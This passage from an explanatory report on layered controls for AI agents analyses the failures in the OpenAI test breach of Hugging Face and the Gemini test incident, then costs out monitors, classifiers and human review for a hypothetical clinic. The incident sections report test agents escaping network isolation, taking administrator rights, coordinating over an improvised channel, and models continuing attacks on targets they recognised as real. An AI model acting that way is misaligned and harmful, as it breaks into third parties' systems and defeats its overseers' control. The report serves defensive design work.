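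Complete mediation failed because the agents found indirect routes to the internet that the network controls didn't cover. The premise that nobody can alter the check unnoticed was also in doubt, because by 19 July the agents had gained administrator rights over a cluster that supported OpenAI's isolated test machines.

Detection worked several times without leading to a lasting stop:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet.
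- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test and advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a supporting service and shut that service down. The leaders in charge did not know how significant the agents' communication was.
- On 7 July, the tests resumed. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and they compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

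Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes from the report that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. A circuit breaker tied to the June alert could have stopped the run two weeks before the breach. It would also have needed a stricter restart rule, because the early July repairs closed the routes staff had found but left the agents' cooperation unexplained. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

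A monitor might have helped too. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible but probably flattering, because OpenAI made the monitors better at detecting this behaviour after studying the incident.

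The breach also shows why the last column of the table may be too optimistic. That column treats each violation as a separate attempt, but these agents kept trying and shared what they found, so once one agent had found a gap, others could use it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198.

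### The Gemini test and its shared evaluator

According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google confirmed that the model entered three real companies' systems in May 2026, during a test conducted by the evaluation company Irregular. Gemini's task was to obtain information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, and a configuration error had connected the test to the internet.

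Complete mediation failed here because an unintended route was open. The scope was also ambiguous, because the target's name fitted a real company as well as the invented one it was meant to identify.

Network isolation would have been the most useful layer if somebody had tested it before each run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes similar incidents in Irregular's environments and lists checking every internet route in advance among the measures that could have prevented them.

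Checking where each connection goes is much easier than monitoring for suspicious behaviour, because the test asks the model to behave suspiciously. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that existing tools flag most of the legitimate attacks in the company's tests, while the real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If a monitor flagged 60% of legitimate runs, staff would have to examine about 6,000 runs to find one incident.

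The model's own judgement is a weak last layer. According to Google, Gemini stopped once it realised the companies were real, but by then it had entered their systems. In four of the runs Anthropic reviewed, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but continued.

The Irregular case also shows how one operator can undermine defences that look separate. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have different models and safety staff, but all four used Irregular's environments and had incidents. Anthropic found its incidents only by reviewing 141,006 test runs in July, although the earliest dated from April. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular notified the affected labs in late July, about two months after the Gemini runs.

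It is less clear how many separate mistakes Irregular made. Irregular traces the disclosures to one scenario, but Anthropic's three incidents involved three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts think Irregular's account leaves key questions unanswered. According to Semafor, Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

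Both cases come from tests with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often a full set of layers would fail in ordinary use. They are better evidence about isolation, which a deployed agent needs as much as one being tested.

### Gaps between working layers

Layers can also fail together when each one does exactly what its designers specified.

Suppose the clinic discovers a fraud and lowers its refund limit from 50 to 30 euros. The gate hasn't loaded the new rule yet, so it approves a refund of 45 euros and signs an attestation that names the old rule. The insurer's list still includes that rule, so the signature verifies and the money goes out. To prevent this, the wallet can store the current rule's version number and reject approvals made under earlier versions. The clinic should update the wallet before the gate. Refunds will then fail for a few minutes,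 which is better than paying them under the old limit.

Raising a limit can cause the opposite problem. If the contract delays any looser rule by 48 hours, the gate may approve a 60-euro refund on Monday that the contract rejects until Wednesday.

OpenAI warns in its technical report that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap. Each change may look safe to the person who makes it, so someone has to retest the whole system afterwards.

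A queue creates a different gap. Suppose the clinic queues refunds during the day and pays them at six. If the breaker detects a surge at four and stops the assistant, the wallet still pays everything in the queue at six, including the refunds that caused the surge, because the gate has already approved them.

The wallet should therefore check the breaker's state immediately before paying. If the breaker is open, the wallet should hold the queued refunds until a receptionist has reviewed them and removed any that staff have since paid by hand. Otherwise, patients will be paid twice when the system restarts. The problem grows when agents delegate work. *Distributional AGI Safety* would require a reliable record of every process that an agent has started or passed to others, so that an overseer can stop them too.

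People can weaken several layers with one adjustment. Suppose staff are tired of false alarms and raise the monitor's threshold. False alarms fall from 1% of in-scope outputs to 0.2%, but misses rise from 5% of out-of-scope outputs to 30%. The clinic's breaker counts the monitor's flags and trips at eight in a window of 200 outputs. If a fault puts 5% of outputs out of scope, the breaker now trips in 46% of windows instead of 89%, even though its own settings haven't changed.

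Attestation may not reveal the change either. If the signed statement covers the monitor's program but not its threshold, the insurer will see the same hash as before. The clinic should include the threshold in the attested settings and recalculate the breaker's limit whenever the threshold changes. Fixing the cause of the false alarms would also help, for example by giving the monitor the fasting instructions attached to each booking.

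Two layers can have conflicting requirements. Jin and colleagues publish the check so that outsiders can verify it, whereas *Distributional AGI Safety* would hide the conditions that trigger an intervention, because agents could learn to stay just short of meeting them. An operator could reconcile the two by showing the full settings only to an auditor and publishing a hash of them, but patients would then have to trust the auditor.

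### Several layers or one small gate

Layering is useful because any single control may have an unknown flaw. OpenAI draws this lesson from the July breach and now puts high-risk test workloads behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that a failure of one should not open a route to the internet.

Layering is especially useful when one layer limits the damage rather than checking for the same errors again. If the policy engine and the monitor both miss the same kind of bad payment, a daily cap in the wallet still limits the loss to 500 euros a day. The cap works even if the other layers' failures aren't independent, as long as whatever broke them can't also change or bypass it.

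The case for one small gate is that engineers can examine all of it. A gate with a few hundred lines of code and one key is much easier to test than five services with separate settings, staff and updates. Every added service can also become a new way around the controls. In the July breach, the agents reached the internet mainly through a service that OpenAI had installed partly so that test machines wouldn't need direct access.

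More checks also mean more wrongful blocks. If either of two checks can block a reply, and each wrongly blocks 1% of good replies, together they block almost 2% when their errors are independent. The figure is lower if they tend to wrongly block the same replies, but such similar checks may also miss the same violations.

For refunds, the argument for the small gate seems stronger because engineers can test the rule thoroughly. Another limit, set by the bank or by a contract the supplier can't change, would protect against a bug in the gate without adding much complexity.

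Every gate for medical advice makes some errors, so the clinic needs either several checks that differ in what they read and how they work, or an assistant restricted to prepared replies. It can measure each check's contribution by switching it off in a test copy and replaying known violations. If the number of misses hardly changes, the check mostly duplicates the others, and the clinic should replace it with one that differs more from them.

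## What the layers cost to build and run

Every layer makes patients wait longer, uses more computing and blocks some legitimate requests. Somebody also has to keep the scope up to date, and staff have to review flags and restart the system after a halt. Researchers mostly measure the waiting and the computing, but for a clinic the staff time is probably much more expensive.

### Delay from fixed rules

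*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a program that checks what AI agents try to do on a developer's own computer. In 14 test calls on a Mac, a decision took 0.198 milliseconds on average and 0.745 at most. Thirteen decisions were as expected. In the other test, the program should have asked the user whether to let an agent delete a temporary folder. It refused outright because the command began with the same characters as a forbidden one that erases the whole disk.

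Fourteen calls is a small sample, but other measurements agree. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) reports about 0.1 to 0.26 milliseconds per call over 10,000 repetitions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* reports that its checks took less than a thousandth of a millisecond in simulation, but estimates that messages between programs would add 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds on a real robot. Delivering the request to the checker can therefore take far longer than applying the rule.

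Like *AgentBouncer*, *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs its rules inside the operating system. One rule stops an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed, however the agent starts the commit. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the time taken to replay an agent's recorded actions and 6.5% to the time taken to build the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%.

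ActPlane checks every program start and file open, and the kernel build does both constantly. Opening a file took 6.9 microseconds with ActPlane and 0.6 without it. No rule fired during these measurements, so they leave out the time an agent loses when ActPlane blocks an action and the agent has to try something else.

### Delay from a model's judgement

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, check an agent's whole sequence of tool calls against the written instructions for its tools. On 152 recorded runs, this took 4.38 seconds per run:

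- Turning the recorded calls into a standard list of events took 0.063 seconds.
- Having a language model translate the written instructions into formal rules took 4.05 seconds, or 92.5% of the total.
- Checking the events against the rules with a solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, took 0.27 seconds.

Li and colleagues suggest saving the translated rules for reuse, which would reduce the time to about a third of a second. But the translation uses the names of tools and files that appear in the run, so an operator might have to repeat it when the agent starts using a new tool or file.

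A fixed rule is fast because it only compares a few values. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token it reads, so a model with 3 billion active parameters needs about 6 trillion operations to read a 1,000-token prompt.

Caching can remove much of the computation a scope check needs. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. The model reads the scope and the message, then writes a single token that means "allow" or "block". About 93% of the prompt is the same every time, so the server reuses its earlier work on that part and processes only the rest. Nine in ten checks finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds on one accelerator, excluding network time. Each exchange needs two checks, one for the request and one for the reply.

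A less specialised design can be far slower. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tests a guardrail for security-monitoring software. A message that passes all three checks needs three model calls and takes about 10 to 15 seconds, a delay that might well lead a patient to give up and telephone instead.

A control layer can use more computing power without adding delay. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports a test in which a separate guard model on a second graphics processor added no delay, because it finished its check before the main model had finished a 200-token reply. It still used about 140 gibibytes of memory. An operator can hide the delay this way when checking a question, but not when checking a complete reply, because that check can't start until the reply is finished.

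### Legitimate work that fails

A wrongly refused patient loses much more time than one who waits an extra half second. False alarm rates vary too widely for an operator to rely on another system's figure. An untuned classifier in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) flagged 85 of 238 (36%) legitimate questions that contained alarming words. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), agents completed 62% of safe tasks without a guardrail and 45% with one that raised many false alarms. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's check wrongly blocks less than 1% of messages in production, although the rate was 3.6% on their own benchmark.

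Using a smaller model to save resources can lead to more refusals of users' legitimate requests. The smallest model Uber tested responded in a median of 81 milliseconds, compared with 95 for the one it chose. But it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the chosen model approved at least 99%.

### A monthly budget for the clinic

Suppose the clinic has grown and its assistant now produces 5,000 outputs a day. The budget below compares a gate that applies only fixed rules to tool calls, the same gate with a text classifier for replies, and a full stack with attestation and a ledger. It rests on these assumptions:

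- The assistant writes 4,500 replies and 500 tool calls a day in 1,250 conversations, on 30 days a month.
- One reply in a thousand is out of scope. The classifier misses 5% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The gate replaces every flagged reply with a prepared message.
- The policy engine sends ten tool calls a day to the receptionist, five of them only because a record is wrong.
- Each wrongful block affects a different patient.
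- A review takes two minutes, including an answer to any patient who was wrongly refused. A breaker trips once a month, and restarting takes two hours.
- A receptionist costs 25 euros an hour and a technician 60. Maintenance takes 5 technician hours a month for the rules, 15 with the classifier and 30 for the full stack.
- A euro equals a dollar, since the other estimates are rougher than the exchange rate.

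The classifier's assumed error rates are close to Uber's published ones. The staff times are guesses because none of these studies measured them. A clinic should replace them with its own times.

Serverworks' *AgentCore Gateway + Policy の料金を整理する*, a Japanese integrator's blog post, gives the Amazon Web Services (AWS) price in March 2026 as $0.000025 per policy check. The clinic's 500 daily checks would cost about one cent. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists about 0.26 euros per 1,000 text units for a filter that detects forbidden topics, or 2.33 euros a day for the clinic if each question and each reply counts as one unit. This price is only a stand-in, because the clinic needs a check that recognises permitted topics.

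The full stack adds the cost of the $138 machine used in the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, assuming one machine can handle the traffic, plus half a cent to record each conversation's log on the ledger.

| | Rules only | Rules and classifier | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay per reply | None | 0.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Added delay per refund | Under 1 ms, plus network time | Same | About 12 s for the ledger record |
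| Machine cost per month | Under €1 | €70 | €400 |
| Items to review per day | 10 | 59 | 59 |
| Review and restart hours per month | 12 | 61 | 61 |
| Patients wrongly refused per day | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Out-of-scope replies delivered per month | 135 | 7 | 7 |
| Total cost per month | €600 | €2,500 | €3,700 |

Staff time makes up almost the whole cost of the two cheaper options and about nine-tenths of the full stack's cost. The false alarm rate matters most. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% without missing more violations would save the clinic about 1,000 euros a month in reviews, more than twice the full stack's machine cost. At the 3.6% rate that Uber measured on its benchmark, the receptionist would have to review 176 items a day, which would take almost six hours.

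The full stack lets through as many out-of-scope replies as the cheaper gate with a classifier. The extra 1,200 euros a month pays for evidence that the check ran and for rules that the supplier can't change alone.

### Keeping the scope up to date

A scope needs more work after its first version is written. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give their agents. Of 1,127 rules that software could check by observing the system or its files, only 26% named everything needed to apply them. The others relied on knowledge of the project or the current task. For example, software can't enforce "Run the full test suite" until somebody specifies the command, which can change whenever the project does.

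A language model can draft the rules. AWS offers a service that turns plain language into formal policies. Compliance staff can change these policies without touching the agent's code, according to AWS's announcement *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). According to Serverworks, translation costs $0.13 per 1,000 tokens, so translating a 300-token rule costs about four cents.

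Checking the draft rules takes more work. VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations but flagged 8 of 80 compliant runs, some because the model had mistranslated the instructions into rules. In one case, the instructions restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk", and the resulting rule flagged an agent for moving a single event. A person who knew the purpose of the rule would probably have noticed the missing word.

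Additional rules can also make a scope worse. Pal and colleagues found that a list of permitted purposes worked best after they revised it once in response to its errors. When they added a list of forbidden purposes, missed violations fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but wrongful blocks rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. The clinic's ban on medical advice may still be worthwhile, but the clinic should measure how many appointment questions the ban blocks.

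Almost any change to the system requires work on several layers:

| Change | Scope | Thresholds | Attestation and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tool for sending reminders | Add rules for recipients and wording | Set a normal rate for the breaker | Approve the new rules' hash |
| A new version of the assistant's model | Usually unchanged | Measure both error rates again, because the replies will read differently | Approve a new hash if the attestation covers the model |
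| A new regulation on health information | Change what the assistant may say | Test the affected topics again | Update the insurer's list and the wallet together |

Releasing a new version of a scope at Uber takes several steps. The version must first pass tests on clear cases, attacks and samples of real traffic that were not used to write it. It then runs in shadow mode, where it judges real messages without blocking any. A person has to approve every activation, and the new version first takes effect on limited traffic. If it causes problems, Uber keeps or restores the old one. Pal and colleagues don't say how many people this takes.

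A hosted check can also change without any action by the operator. AWS tells customers that updates to its guardrails apply automatically and recommends continued testing. The clinic's false alarm rate could therefore double overnight, even though its configuration and attested program haven't changed. Replaying a fixed set of labelled conversations every night would reveal the change at little cost.

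### Reviewers who stop reading

The budget assumes that the receptionist reads every item carefully. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if she gets tired. After ℓ reviews, her reliability is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews she can do before her attention declines. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 50, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 72% let 22% through, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous actions reached her.

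If the receptionist can do 50 careful reviews a day, the 59 reviews in the budget would lower her reliability to 82% by the end of the day. With 176 reviews, her reliability would fall to the minimum of 20% at the 90th and stay there for the remaining 86. Turan assumed the shape of this curve rather than measuring it in real people, but it shows why more false alarms can also mean more missed violations.

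Some evidence suggests that real reviewers do become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Over time, approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for the coding agent Copilot and by 3.8 points for Devin, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Better code could explain some of the extra approvals, but according to the paper, habituation is the better explanation for the drop in effort.

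Users may also switch the control off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. The sample includes only incidents, so it doesn't show how common this setting is among all users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, have named approval fatigue as a core weakness of human review.

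The remedies take staff time too. *Habituation at the Gate* suggests rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewers should regularly practise the task without AI and shouldn't benefit from approving an output. For example, a supplier's employee who is paid per completed booking would be a poor choice to review the clinic's flags.

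### When each layer is worth its cost

Fixed rules are worth having for almost any assistant that can spend money or change records, because they cost little and their errors are usually easy to correct. An assistant that can only choose among prepared replies needs much less control. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* likewise predicts that a full governance layer would have limited benefit for systems that do one well-understood task in a tightly constrained setting.

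The classifier's value depends on what the out-of-scope replies contain. In the budget, it costs 1,900 euros a month more than rules alone, stops 128 out-of-scope replies and wrongly blocks 1,350 good ones. Suppose each wrongful block also costs the patient two euros' worth of time. The classifier then pays for itself if the average reply it stops would have caused at least

(1,900 + 1,350 × 2) / 128 ≈ 36 euros

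of harm. An answer to an algebra problem does nothing like that much harm, but a wrong dose for a child could do far more. The clinic might therefore do better with a classifier that looks only for medical advice and lets the algebra through, provided that it raises fewer false alarms.

Human approval makes sense for actions that are rare and hard to reverse. If staff can undo a mistake the same day, checking the log daily takes less staff time than approving every action. A circuit breaker is worth having even for reversible actions, because undoing two hundred of them takes all day. It costs little to run if the layer already counts the relevant events, but each false trip takes staff time.

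Attestation is worth its cost only if somebody outside relies on the check and has reason to doubt that the operator runs it. If the clinic ran its own assistant and answered to nobody else for it, it would learn almost nothing from a signed statement. If an insurer lowered the clinic's premium by more than the cost of attestation, the clinic would save money by buying it. A supplier with many customers can also attest at a lower cost per customer. The budget's 15 extra technician hours cost one clinic 900 euros a month, but a supplier that attests the same program for a thousand clinics could spread that cost across them, at less than one euro a month each.

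A ledger is worth its cost when the parties don't trust each other and can't agree on anyone to hold the money or enforce the limits. The clinic and its supplier can probably agree on a bank. A separate account that the clinic tops up to 500 euros once a day would cap the loss in much the same way, without a stablecoin or a smart contract to maintain. The case for a ledger is stronger when agents from many companies trade with strangers in several countries and no single bank or court serves them all.
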